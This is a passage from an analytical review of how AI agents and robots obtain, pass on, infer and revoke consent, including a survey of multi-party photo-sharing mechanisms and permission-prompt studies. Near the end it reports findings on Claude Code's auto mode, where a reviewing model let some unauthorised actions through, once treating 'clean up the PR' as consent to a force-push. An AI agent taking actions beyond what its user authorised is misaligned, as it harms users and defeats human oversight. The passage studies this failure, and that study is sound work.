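⟨Ben, {bring tray, lift arm}, {bedroom, arm}, [08:00, 12:00], {touch neck}, 0⟩

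P defaults to 0, which is sensible, but a yes-or-no value can't express "you may pass this on once", which the biobank logic could express. The tuple also has no field for the robot that receives the consent. This matters in Haklidir's factory scenario, where the system is supposed to detect that a logistics robot isn't among the robots a worker agreed to work with.

A tracker measures how far the permission has drifted from the original:

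ScopeCreep(n) = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

S₀ is the original scope, and Cₙ is what the robot at step n believes it is allowed to do. Both are sets of combinations of action, place and time. If the last robot has 20 such combinations and Ben agreed to 18 of them, the ratio is 1 − 18/20 = 0.1. The ratio counts all combinations equally, so it is just as low whether the two extra ones are injections or trips with a tray.

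Haklidir proposes a separate risk score, Γ, which determines whether the robots should ask the person again:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A(S)

IR measures how irreversible the action is, Δt is the time since consent as a share of the maximum allowed, D is the length of the chain as a share of its maximum, and A(S) measures how ambiguous the consent was. All four range from 0 to 1, and their weights add up to 1. The robots ask for consent again if Γ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.45 in the example.

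In that example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse delegates medication delivery to a pharmacy robot, which delegates to a bedside robot the task of giving the patient the medication. Three of a maximum of eight hours have passed. Haklidir compares this with moving a pillow.

| | Weight | Medication | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
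| Time since consent | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of chain, out of five | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Γ** | | **0.495** | **0.215** |

The arithmetic is correct, and the system asks about the medication but not the pillow. However, Haklidir chose all the values for illustration, and small changes reverse the result. If the maximum length of a chain were ten instead of five, the medication would score 0.435 and the robot would give it without asking. If only one hour had passed since the patient consented, the medication would score 0.445 and the robot would also give it without asking.

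Neither change would improve the patient's consent. In Haklidir's own analysis, giving medication isn't among the actions the patient permitted, but the score has no term for that. It doesn't include P either. The nurse shouldn't have involved the other robots unless the patient explicitly allowed delegation.

Because the score adds its terms, low values can also offset a high one. With these weights, a completely irreversible action right after an unambiguous consent, at the first step of the chain, would score only 0.44. Haklidir addresses this with a separate rule that a robot must always ask before an action with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more. This rule doesn't prevent the opposite error of asking about trivial actions. If five robots took the full eight hours to move a pillow under a vague instruction, with an ambiguity of 0.8, the score would be 0.6 and someone would have to ask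 the patient.

Checking the definite conditions first would be safer. Whatever the score, a robot shouldn't act if the action is outside A, the time window has closed or P forbids the delegation. The score could then help when the consent probably covers the action but its wording leaves some doubt.

The score and tracker are part of a larger design called CoRVE, which nobody appears to have built. Haklidir describes the notation as scaffolding rather than a specification a computer could run, and reports no experiment. CoRVE also doesn't model withdrawal, so if the patient said "no more robots today", the score for the medication would stay at 0.495.

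### Is there a gap in EU law?

Haklidir also examines the AI Act, the GDPR, the Machinery Regulation and the revised Product Liability Directive, and finds that none treats the passing of consent between agents as a separate problem. This finding seems right for physical actions, but some of the detailed ratings are doubtful.

The GDPR has rules that govern a chain of delegation, although they bind organisations rather than robots. Under Article 28, a company that processes data for another needs authorisation before it brings in a third, and must impose the same data protection duties on that third company. Article 19 requires whoever controls the data to tell recipients about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In a comparison, Haklidir nevertheless rates the GDPR as having no provision on chains of delegation or systems of several agents.

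The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, gets the highest rating for irreversible actions. It determines who pays after a defective product causes harm, but doesn't require a robot to be more careful with an injection than with a pillow. Haklidir acknowledges that the directive applies only after harm has occurred.

The choice of these four laws also makes the gap look larger than it is. National law mainly governs consent to medical treatment in the EU, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent. A hospital whose robots gave a patient medication without her consent could hardly defend itself on the grounds that the AI Act doesn't mention chains of robots. She already has the right, but no technical rules cover how one machine should pass her consent and its limits to another.

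The AI Act won't provide such rules soon, because the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Kadaboina had expected them to apply from August 2026 and create a demand for better records.

### Taking consent back

Anumati and CoRVE are both proposals by a single author, published as preprints, and neither handles withdrawal of consent through a chain of delegation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a user revokes consent partway through a delegated task, the revocation may not reach every agent. Two other groups worked on parts of this problem in 2026, though they treat it as access control rather than consent.

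Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, ask which agents should lose their permission when someone withdraws theirs. Suppose Alice's assistant and Erin, who is organising the meeting with Alice, have each separately permitted Carol's agent to send invitations. If Alice withdraws her permission, a system that cuts off everyone further down the chain will stop Carol's agent, although Erin's permission still stands. A system that covers only the agents in Alice's own company may fail to stop an agent elsewhere whose only permission came from her.

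VERA treats delegations as a graph, G, with an arrow from each agent to those it has authorised. When somebody withdraws a delegation e, the agents that should lose their permission are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The set reach(G) contains the agents that can trace their permission back to someone entitled to grant it. The formula subtracts from this set the agents that can still do so once e is removed. Simultaneous withdrawals need a joint calculation. If Alice and Erin both withdraw at noon and the system handles each withdrawal separately, each calculation still includes the other woman's permission, so Carol's agent keeps sending invitations.

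Liu and colleagues ran 25 test cases 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of the 25 cases, at least one agent had permission from more than one source. VERA preserved the permission in all 320 instances where cutting off the whole chain would have wrongly removed it. This mainly confirms that the program follows the formula, which was also used to define the correct answers.

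The formula assumes that one valid source of permission is enough. That is reasonable for access to a shared tool. But if the meeting needs both organisers' agreement, Alice's withdrawal should stop the invitations even if Erin still agrees. Liu and colleagues say that such cases need a different formula. They also leave out how agents learn of a withdrawal, which is the problem CoRVE leaves open.

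*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what happens to work already under way. Suppose Alice cancels the task, her assistant confirms the cancellation, and the system revokes its token. A mail service may already have accepted an invitation for delivery at 12:05 and may not check the token again before sending it.

Their protocol first stops anyone from issuing new permissions that depend on Alice's. Each service then installs a barrier at the point where an action takes effect, and accounts for every task it has accepted or passed on. The result is "quiescent" if nothing more can happen on Alice's authority, "not quiescent" if something still can, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A service that doesn't answer counts as indeterminate, however long Alice waits.

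In the tests, two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only stopped new permissions let a scheduled action go ahead. Runs that also installed the barrier blocked it. The tests were simulations without real outside services, and the guarantee doesn't extend to services that offer no way to check or stop their work. The protocol also lets an action through if it reaches a service after Alice has withdrawn consent but before the barrier is up, as long as the service records it. This may be unavoidable in practice, but the record should show that Alice had not consented to that action.

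Withdrawal may not release Alice from what her agent agrees to in the meantime either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but the principal can remain bound to someone who dealt with the agent in good faith without knowing of the revocation. So Alice also needs to notify the venue.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should stop pending work and, where applicable, require agents to delete the data they hold. Alice could add a similar duty to her terms, requiring any agent that has sent an invitation to cancel it when she withdraws consent. If Dan has already read his invitation, somebody will still have to tell him that he is no longer invited.

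## Who must consent when several people have a stake?

At a beach party, Alice took a photo of herself with Ben, Carol and Erin. She wants to post it, and Carol and Erin are happy for her to. Ben looks drunk in it and objects.

Apeiron and colleagues' model allows only one owner per resource. If the photo is Alice's, her assistant needs nobody's consent, and the model doesn't consider Ben's objection. If the modeller lists each face as a separate resource, Alice needs consent from all three of the others, and Ben can stop her. The way the modeller lists resources therefore determines whether the owner decides or everyone must agree, even though nobody has chosen a rule for groups.

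Software also has to work out who has a stake. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (2014) describes how two agents can negotiate who sees a photo of both their users, but somebody must identify the co-owners first. *Proposing an Interactive Audit Pipeline for Visual Privacy Research* (2021) lists several sources of conflict over an image. A person may appear in it, be responsible for a child who does, or have it on their phone. Strangers in the background are easy to miss, and *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (2021) found very little work on protecting them.

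### Four rules for one photo

Suppose the four friends are the only people with a stake. The weights in the third row are invented.

| Rule | What happens | Whose right it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may post | Alice posts the photo | Ben's. Carol and Erin agree, but nobody had to ask them |
| Majority | Alice posts it, by three votes to one | Ben's |
| Weighted stakes | If Alice's stake counts 3, Carol's and Erin's 1 each and Ben's 4, Alice posts it by 5 to 4. If Ben's counts 6, it stays private | Ben's in the first case, nobody's in the second |
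| A veto for each | The photo stays private | Nobody's, though Alice can't publish a picture of herself |

Most social networks use the first rule. Keküllüoğlu, Kökciyan and Yolum (2018) object in *Preserving privacy as social responsibility in online social networks* that this rule lets the person who shares decide, generally without regard for everyone else affected.

A majority vote looks fairer, but Carol and Erin have no power over the duty Alice owes Ben, so their votes shouldn't affect it.

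Weighting at least accounts for how much the photo matters to each person. But somebody has to set the weights, and people who report their own have a reason to exaggerate. A large group could also outweigh Ben even if each member cared only slightly.

A veto fits consent best, because if Ben objects, Alice cannot claim that he let her publish his picture. But one person could then block a graduation photo of sixty people. Most users find a veto too restrictive, according to *Privacy for Everyone* (Aydın, Demir and Yolum, 2026).

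A veto may be less restrictive if people can negotiate before anyone uses it. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Jose Such and Natalia Criado, 2015) cites evidence that users are generally willing to accommodate others and make some concessions. Alice could crop the photo, show it only to the people in it, or blur Ben's face, which some systems do automatically. Blurring might satisfy Ben if he is worried about strangers, but his colleagues may still recognise him by his shirt.

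### Agents that argue

Nobody wants to hold this discussion about every picture, so researchers have built agents to do it for their users. Kökciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum (2016), in *An Argumentation Approach for Resolving Privacy Disputes in Online Social Networks*, describe a system called PriArg, whose agents try to persuade one another. In their example, with Ben in the place of their Bob, Alice wants to post a picture that shows a wristband from Oktoberfest. The dispute can go through four steps:

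1. Ben's agent refuses. The wristband suggests that he was at a festival, and he rejects any post that places him at one.
2. Alice's agent replies that a shop called Gifty sells the same wristband, so it doesn't show that he was there.
3. Ben's agent consults another agent and argues that Gifty's website is down, so the shop must have closed.
4. Alice's agent answers that Gifty has a second website.

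Each reply attacks an assumption in the previous argument, such as the assumption that the wristband isn't an ordinary object. When neither agent can attack any further, a program computes which arguments survive. The picture stays private if the dispute ends after step 1 or 3, and Alice posts it if the dispute ends after step 2 or 4.

The researchers asked 36 people in interviews and 68 people online about some of these situations. Over 90% of each group agreed with PriArg's result that Alice shouldn't post after step 1 or step 3. After step 2, PriArg allows her to post. The interview participants had been told to set their own privacy preferences aside, and 19 of the 36 agreed with this result, but 79% of the online participants would have kept the picture private. Kökciyan and colleagues suggest that a more sceptical way of choosing the winning arguments would protect Ben better.

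PriArg's deeper problem as a model of consent is that it treats Ben's refusal as a conclusion that Alice's agent may refute, although people don't normally need a good reason to refuse. If Ben had given his agent a flat rule against every picture of himself, Alice's agent would apparently have had no assumption to attack, so he does worse for having explained himself. He also has to reveal that he is worried about the festival.

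Later systems dealt with some of this. Agents in *PACCART* (2023) can conceal their users' privacy requirements to different degrees and team up with agents pursuing the same outcome. *Contextual Integrity for Argumentation-based Privacy Reasoning*, by Ogunniye and Kökciyan, combines argumentation with Nissenbaum's idea that a setting's norms determine which flows of information are appropriate.

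### Agents that bid

PANO uses an auction instead of an argument. *Agents for Preserving Privacy* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2020) explains that each person's agent bids credits on one of three actions: no sharing, limited sharing or public sharing. The action with the highest total bid wins.

Suppose the agents for Alice, Carol and Erin bid 10, 4 and 4 for public sharing, and Ben's agent bids 13 for no sharing. Public sharing wins by 18 to 13. Without Alice's bid it would have lost by 8 to 13, so her bid decided the outcome and she pays a tax of 5, the difference. Carol and Erin pay no tax, because removing either bid alone would still leave public sharing ahead by 14 to 13. This is the Clarke tax, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 to discourage people from exaggerating how much they care.

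PANO adds a maximum bid and gives every agent half that amount after each auction, so nobody can bid the maximum every time. It also makes credits from one group of people valid only within that group. Otherwise two friends could save up credits on trivial pictures of each other and then outbid Ben.

Ben loses the auction and doesn't receive the tax. He keeps his 13 credits, which may help him win the next auction, but they are little use to him if this was the only photo he minded. Clarke's tax also encourages honest bids only if people pay nothing else. In later descriptions of these auctions, winners pay their bids as well, which gives an agent a reason to bid less than the photo is worth to its user.

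Ulusoy and Yolum's PANOLA agent learns to do this. It starts from its user's stated preference, tries different ranges of bids, and favours those that have won with low bids. They tested it in ten runs of 100 auctions against a single opponent that always wanted the opposite and never changed its bid. PANOLA was soon winning every auction when it had unlimited credits, but won about 60% with the normal allowance. The results show that learning to bid helps an agent get its user's way, but not that the pair's privacy improved, since every win for PANOLA was a loss for the other person.

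An agent must know what its user wants before it can bid sensibly, and in 2021 Kurtan and Yolum worked on learning those preferences. That year, Mosca and Such published ELVIRA, an agent that weighs its user's values and the benefit of sharing, and explains its recommendation. Aydın and colleagues report that ELVIRA outperformed earlier methods in balancing the two and in users' satisfaction with the explanations. An explanation might help Ben accept a result he dislikes, but the result still wouldn't be his choice.

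### Agents that consider the others

*Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind* (Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) starts from human behavior, drawing on a study in which 40 participants each bid on 16 group pictures. Each picture combined a photo of the participant with photos of three other people. The three other bidders were programs. Participants could revise their choices after seeing the others' choices. They switched between sharing and not sharing 52 times, and in 36 of those cases they gave up on sharing because others preferred privacy.

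The researchers then built agents that predict what the others want, and ran each one through 1,000 simulated auctions, ten times. The three agents in the lower rows of the table also learned from the others' earlier decisions.

| What the agent does | Pictures shared against its own user's wishes | Pictures shared against someone else's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the others | 190 | 365 |
| Follows the expected majority | 246 | 368 |
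| Fights for its user | 106 | 375 |
| Protects everyone's privacy | 110 | 225 |

The last agent bids high when its own user wants privacy and gives way when most of the others want it. It protects its user almost as well as the selfish agent does, and it protects the others much better. Still, in 225 of 1,000 rounds the group shared a picture that at least one other person wanted to keep private. Erdogan and colleagues call each of these a privacy violation, even though the auction worked as designed.

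The 2026 paper by Aydın and colleagues gives agents more detailed preferences. A user rates features of a picture from −1 to 1 instead of just choosing "share" or "don't share". One person in their example likes beach pictures (0.8) but avoids night pictures (−0.6), and the picture shows a beach at night. On content it hadn't seen before, an agent that considered other people's privacy shared fewer pictures against somebody else's wishes with these ratings than with one overall score per picture. The number fell from 80 to 59 per 1,000 auctions in one dataset and from 92 to 67 in another. On the content it had trained on, the number fell only from 227 to 221, with a standard deviation of about 65, so the difference could easily be chance.

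Considering others made almost no difference in the first dataset, where a purely selfish agent with the same detailed ratings caused 62 such cases and the considerate one caused 59. The difference was large in the second dataset, where the selfish agent caused 113 and the considerate one 67. All the preferences were artificial, and no people took part.

The ratings are also a flawed record of consent, because something a person likes in a picture can cancel out their refusal to share it. The simulation finds a user's overall wish by averaging their ratings for the features in the picture. The paper says the person who avoids night pictures would not share a beach picture taken at night, but their ratings for it average 0.1. The simulation's simplest agents treat that as indecision and would choose at random whether to support sharing.

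Agents built on language models can follow such conditions in ordinary language. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a set of privacy tests, includes a prompt instructing an agent that writes to a group to apply the most restrictive rule among all the recipients. This resembles a veto, but it depends on the agent obeying the prompt. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that language-model agents become more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing their peers do it. If Carol's and Erin's agents talk freely about the party, Ben's agent may start to do so too.

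### Has Ben consented if he loses the vote?

Suppose the friends hold an auction and Ben loses. He has been overruled, but he hasn't agreed to the post, so a record that lists his consent as "given" would be false.

A defender of the auction could reply that Ben agreed to the procedure. Flatmates who agree to draw lots for the largest bedroom can't complain that they never consented to the result. In Hohfeld's terms, Ben gave the group a power over his claim, and the group used it.

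The 2025 model can express this without a new kind of consent, by making the vote a condition of Ben's authorisation:

⟨Ben, Alice, majorityAgrees ∧ ¬summerOver, ⟨posted, benImage⟩⟩

Alice may post Ben's image until the end of the summer if a majority agrees. If Carol and Erin sign the same terms, the group has majority rule, and each person has consented to it.

This reply works only if Ben agreed to the procedure, knowing roughly what it could decide. Using an app that runs auctions in the background isn't enough, for the reasons Pitkin gave about tacit consent to government. His agreement is also limited in scope, so agreeing to a vote on party pictures doesn't cover a picture of him in hospital. And it binds only those who gave it, so the friends can't vote to give up the privacy of a stranger who appears behind them.

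The hardest limit on majority rule is withdrawal. Under the 2025 model Ben can withdraw at any time, so he could wait until he sees that he is losing and then leave the agreement, which would in practice give him a veto. To prevent this, the group would have to make his consent irrevocable, at least while a vote is under way. That seems acceptable for bedrooms, but much less so for intimate pictures, if Sun is right that people can always revoke consent that concerns their bodies. Where a company relies on Ben's consent, the GDPR also requires that he be able to withdraw it, whatever his friends have voted.

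A sensible compromise would be to keep Ben's veto over whether his face goes online, and use auctions to choose among options that everyone can accept, such as which of five photos to post. If a group wants binding votes, its agents should at least record Ben as "outvoted" and tell him so. He could then ask Alice to reconsider, and nobody could later cite the record as evidence that he had agreed.

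### Unequal stakes and communities

Apeiron leaves multi-party consent to future work, including what its constituents are, how they interact, and how the life cycle changes when more than two agents take part. The photo shows why extending the life cycle is difficult. Alice's consent from Carol may be active while her consent from Ben is deferred, and the model has no state for the photo as a whole. If Erin later allows only friends to see it and Carol allows it only until Christmas, somebody has to combine their terms. Applying the strictest limit of each kind would respect both, but hardly anyone might be able to see Alice's post.

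According to Apeiron, people will also have "varying levels of sovereignty" over a shared resource. Recording who has power over which action would represent this more accurately than giving each person a single number, which would be simplest but would hide differences in kind. Alice took the picture, so she may decide whether to keep the file. Ben may decide whether his face appears in public. If Erin's young son were in the picture, she would decide on his behalf, and his interests should count for more than hers.

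Even that assumes that rights belong to individuals. In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir acknowledges that his format assumes individual authorisation "in the Western liberal tradition", and that collectivist cultures may need communal models. He suggests replacing the single consenting person with a set of people and a consensus function that would combine their answers into one, but he doesn't define the function.

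A model that starts from a set of people may still overlook a community's right to decide. Suppose the photo shows four dancers at a ceremony that the community doesn't allow anyone to photograph. All four could agree to publication without having the authority to permit it. The decision might belong to elders who aren't in the photo, and they might reach it by discussion, without casting votes that a function could count. An agent would need to represent the community as a party with its own say and know who may speak for it.

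Communal authority can also work against the individual. If the elders approve a photo and one dancer objects, treating their consent as hers would override her, just as a majority vote overrides Ben. An agent could protect her by requiring both the community's permission and hers, but a community that regards the decision as entirely its own might reject this as the same individualism.

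## When may an agent act without asking?

An agent that asked everyone with a say over a photo about every decision would be more trouble than doing the job by hand. If it never asked, though, it would post the picture in which Ben looks drunk. Singh wants agents to obtain consent that is "explicit yet not tedious", but he doesn't specify when they may skip the question. There are five common justifications for skipping it: nobody has a right at stake, the other person has shown that they agree, there is no time to ask, they would have agreed if asked, or something more important overrides their right.

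### When nobody's right is at stake

A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need permission to go clockwise round the kitchen table. The owner check from the 2025 model would allow this if the robot's owner also owned the kitchen, but ownership doesn't always determine whether an agent must ask. *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes a hospital patient whose visitors have left cards, flowers and empty Chinese takeaway containers. The janitor can throw out the containers without asking, but not a greeting card, although the patient owns both. People expect a janitor to remove rubbish, and a card that cheers the patient up isn't rubbish. Even asking about the card might be wrong, since the question would reveal that the janitor had thought of throwing it away.

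The need for consent can also arise halfway through an action, and an agent that checked only before it started would miss it. Suppose two students share a library table and one spreads out her books. She doesn't need the other's consent until a book crosses the imaginary line down the middle.

### Signals from people who don't say yes

Researchers in human-robot interaction study how robots should approach, look at and touch people, and have found, for example, that people generally prefer a robot to approach from the front. Sarathy and colleagues argue that such findings won't generalise unless researchers take consent into account, because the same person would presumably welcome an approach from behind if the robot was pushing them out of the way of a car. People's judgements of touch also depend on context, including workplace norms. A robot's gaze can intrude on someone's space much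 as its body can. People rarely give explicit permission to be looked at, so a robot has to notice discomfort and be able to suppress even automatic behaviour, such as turning its eyes towards a face.

People often leave consent unsaid, so a robot waiter would have to infer it from their behaviour. Customers signal that they have finished by arranging their cutlery, pushing the plate away or leaning back. They can also postpone the decision ("not yet", with a palm over the wine glass) or attach a condition ("only if it's the Malbec"). These signals are easy to misread. For example, a man who leaves a nearly empty mug on the bar has probably gone home, unless his bag is still on the chair.

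The common law recognizes *apparent consent*, in which a person doesn't agree but the other party reasonably believes that they do. For example, a nurse might take a new patient's blood pressure without knowing that the patient can't bear to be touched. According to Sarathy and colleagues, apparent consent can protect the nurse from liability, though the act remains morally wrong. It doesn't protect a nurse who knows about the aversion. A robot that remembers what people dislike can therefore rely on custom less often than a stranger can.

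Apparent consent may also satisfy the law without being good enough. A taxi driver takes a route through an area the passenger associates with past trauma, and she says nothing. The driver could probably cite her silence in his defence. But if she has closed her eyes or turned away from the window, he ought to offer another route. Sarathy and colleagues propose rules that connect such cues to behaviour, but they report no experiment on whether a robot can detect them, and they warn that the cues vary between cultures.

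### Locke's highway

John Locke thought that even a traveller on the highway tacitly agrees to the country's laws. Pitkin's objection to tacit consent applies here, because the same laws would bind the traveller even if he hadn't agreed.

The same thing can happen to consent implied by conduct. Sitting down in a restaurant reasonably implies that a waiter may come to the table, and a customer who wants to be left alone can wave him off. But suppose a supermarket puts up a sign at the door saying that customers who enter agree to let its robots scan their faces. Nothing a customer does inside the shop counts as a refusal. If it is the only supermarket in town, she is in much the same position as Locke's traveller.

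An agent could record a customer as consenting to the supermarket's scanning, but the record would be the same for every customer, willing or not, so the agent could not use it to learn whether she was willing. Pitkin would judge a government itself rather than look for its subjects' agreement. By analogy, the supermarket should defend the scanning on its merits, for instance as a way to catch shoplifters, and let people decide whether that reason is good enough.

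### "They would have agreed"

*Presumed consent* applies when someone knows that the other person hasn't agreed but reasonably believes that they would if asked. If a child chases a ball into traffic and a passer-by breaks his arm pushing him clear, the passer-by isn't liable. The same reasoning allows a surgeon to operate on an unconscious patient who could die before she wakes up. The presumption fails if the surgeon knows what the patient wants, for example because she carries a card refusing blood transfusions.

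It also covers trivial contact, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Sarathy and colleagues stress that the law requires an additional justification, for instance that the contact was minor and customary.

*Constructive consent* can apply even when a person openly refuses. If a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident while the driver loudly demands to leave, the law treats the driver as consenting because a reasonable person would. It seems more honest to say that the officer's authority overrides the driver's refusal. An agent that recorded the driver's consent as "given" would store the opposite of what he said.

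An agent relying on *hypothetical consent* acts only on a prediction that the person would agree, even when there is no emergency and the matter isn't trivial. Ben has agreed to the last forty photos that Alice's assistant asked about, so it posts the forty-first without asking, although it could have sent him a message. It may well be right that he would have agreed. But consent is the use of a power, and predicting how Ben would use that power doesn't use it for him, just as reliably forecasting his vote doesn't cast it. Posting without asking also takes away his chance to refuse. If the prediction is wrong and Ben never finds out about the photo, the assistant won't learn of its mistake.

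*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* calls this the "consent inference problem" and leaves it open. Some of the best evidence on how inference goes wrong comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its "auto mode", a separate model reviews the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, reports that in a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the reviewing model let 17% through.

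In most of the misses the developers examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for everything similar. The sample is small, but in each of these cases the user had consented to something and the model misjudged the scope of that consent. The developers tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

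Agents may get better at predicting what their users would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied what influences the permission decisions of 205 people, so that software could make more of those decisions for them. More accurate predictions would reduce unwelcome surprises, but the agent would still be acting on a prediction rather than on the user's answer.

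People often rightly infer consent that nobody has spoken, as when a dinner guest takes an olive without asking. The guest can do this because the host put the olives on the table, both of them know what that means, and she is there to object if the guest takes something she didn't offer. Alice's assistant has only a statistical pattern to go on, and Ben isn't there to object.

Couples are a harder case. A woman who orders dinner for her husband while he parks the car has no signal from him that evening, yet she doesn't wrong him, probably because he has gone along with the habit for years and could end it by telling her to stop. Ben could give Alice's assistant the same freedom by telling it to use its judgement about photos. It would then have his actual consent, but it would still have to work out whether "photos" includes the one from the hospital.

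### When another reason overrides the right

Sometimes an agent has no consent of any kind and still has a good reason to act. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Munindar Singh, who made the case for consent, and Amika Singh of Harvard Law School ask when an agent may legitimately break a norm. They look for answers in court cases, because these record what people concluded after arguing at length over real stakes.

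In *Ploof v. Putnam* (Vermont Supreme Court, 1910), Ploof was sailing with his family when a storm blew up, so he tied his boat to Putnam's dock. Putnam's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified using the dock, so Ploof wasn't trespassing and it was wrong to cast him off. This justification didn't depend on assuming that Putnam would have consented.

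Singh and Singh list several reasons an agent might break a norm: the interests of the person it serves, that person's values, the public interest, and protest against the norm. They test each reason with the three validity claims that Singh also used for consent. If a self-driving car crosses into the oncoming lane and explains that it was avoiding a collision, the *objective* question is whether a collision was imminent. The *subjective* question is whether the car believed it was. The *practical* question is whether avoiding a minor bump was worth risking several head-on crashes.

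American courts normally let therapists keep their notes confidential, but a danger to someone else's life can override a patient's wish for secrecy. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that her parents could sue over the failure to warn her.

The scheme specifies the questions an agent should ask but doesn't answer them. Singh and Singh suggest referring difficult cases to a person or training a system on past ones. They also acknowledge that their cases reflect a Western democratic perspective. "The public interest" is a reason that can be interpreted especially broadly, so an agent that could invoke it freely would seldom need anyone's consent.

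### The borrowed car

Apeiron gives the case of a lent car whose loan conditions become impossible to meet. To make it more specific, suppose Ben's agent has lent Ben's car to Alice for the weekend, on the condition that she returns it by midnight on Sunday. On Sunday evening a river floods the main road between them. Ben is on a long flight and nobody can reach him.

Ben's right is at stake, and nothing he did implies consent to an extension, because he set a deadline. Presumed consent looks more promising, because his agent can't ask him and he would surely rather have a dry car on Monday than a ruined one on Sunday. But his agent should be careful about how much it presumes. If Ben has to drive his mother to hospital at six in the morning, he still wouldn't want Alice to drive through a flood, but he might want his agent to book a taxi.

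Singh and Singh don't discuss this case, but their argument scheme for a client's interest fits it:

- Ben's agent ought to protect Ben's interest in getting his car back undamaged.
- One way to protect it is to depart from the midnight deadline.
- So the agent should depart from the deadline.

The conclusion is provisional and depends on the answers to the three questions. The objective question is whether the road is closed, and the agent should check a traffic service rather than rely only on Alice's word. The subjective question is whether the flood is her real reason for keeping the car. If she had already decided to keep it for some shopping on Monday, the flood is only an excuse. The practical question is whether there is a better option. A bridge upstream might get her back at half past midnight, and driving for thirty minutes without permission seems a smaller departure than keeping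 the car all night.

If the river has cut off every route, Alice should park somewhere safe and wait. She would have no such justification if she were late because unpacking took longer than expected. Singh and Singh make a similar point about a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. Overstating it to get the client a bigger house may trap the client in debt, but giving the same false figure to offset a bank's bias against minorities may be valid.

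Alice is excused only for what the flood makes necessary. She may move the car uphill, but not use it as a taxi, and she has to bring it back once the road reopens. The excuse also doesn't create consent. If Ben authorised his agent only to lend the car until midnight, the agent has no power to give Alice another day. It can choose not to report the car as stolen and keep a record of the expired permission and the reason for the delay, so that Ben can judge when he lands. Alice may still owe Ben compensation, since American courts have generally made people pay for damage they do to others' property out of necessity.

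In the 2025 model, if the terms included the deadline, this consent would end as "violated" whether Alice took the bridge or waited. That result is accurate but not very helpful, because the model has only one level of violation.

### Do people read what they approve?

Asking for consent every time is a safe policy only if people consider each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier post. This is weak evidence by itself that users approve without thinking, since most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would approve too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do refuse when they can see what they are deciding.

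Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. The people who got through fifty prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. But even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue can't explain most of those misses, and reducing the number of prompts probably wouldn't prevent them.

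This may be partly because the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks harmless, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file.

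In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, and one interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all. Practitioners paid more attention to risky or unexpected requests.

People outside the software industry did better with requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

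Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the study can't establish that, partly because this group saw only the actions that their own rules required the assistant to ask about.

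Not all of these approvals were mistakes. The study counts $12 of travel insurance as overreach because the task didn't call for it, but a participant who read the request and wanted the insurance did consent to it. Approving a request without reading it counts as consent in the 2025 model, which requires only an outward act, but it fails Singh's criterion of attention.

### What each way of asking costs

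The three interfaces in that study are directly comparable because all participants supervised the same simulated day. The other policies in the table come from separate work.

| Policy | Cost of asking | Errors | Role of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 prompts, 142 seconds | 40% of overreach went through | None |
| Standing rules written by the user | 10.9 prompts, 129 seconds including setup | 60% went through | Only through the rule on deletion |
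| A model reviews each action and refers some to the user | 10 prompts, 120 seconds | 46% went through | Not reported |
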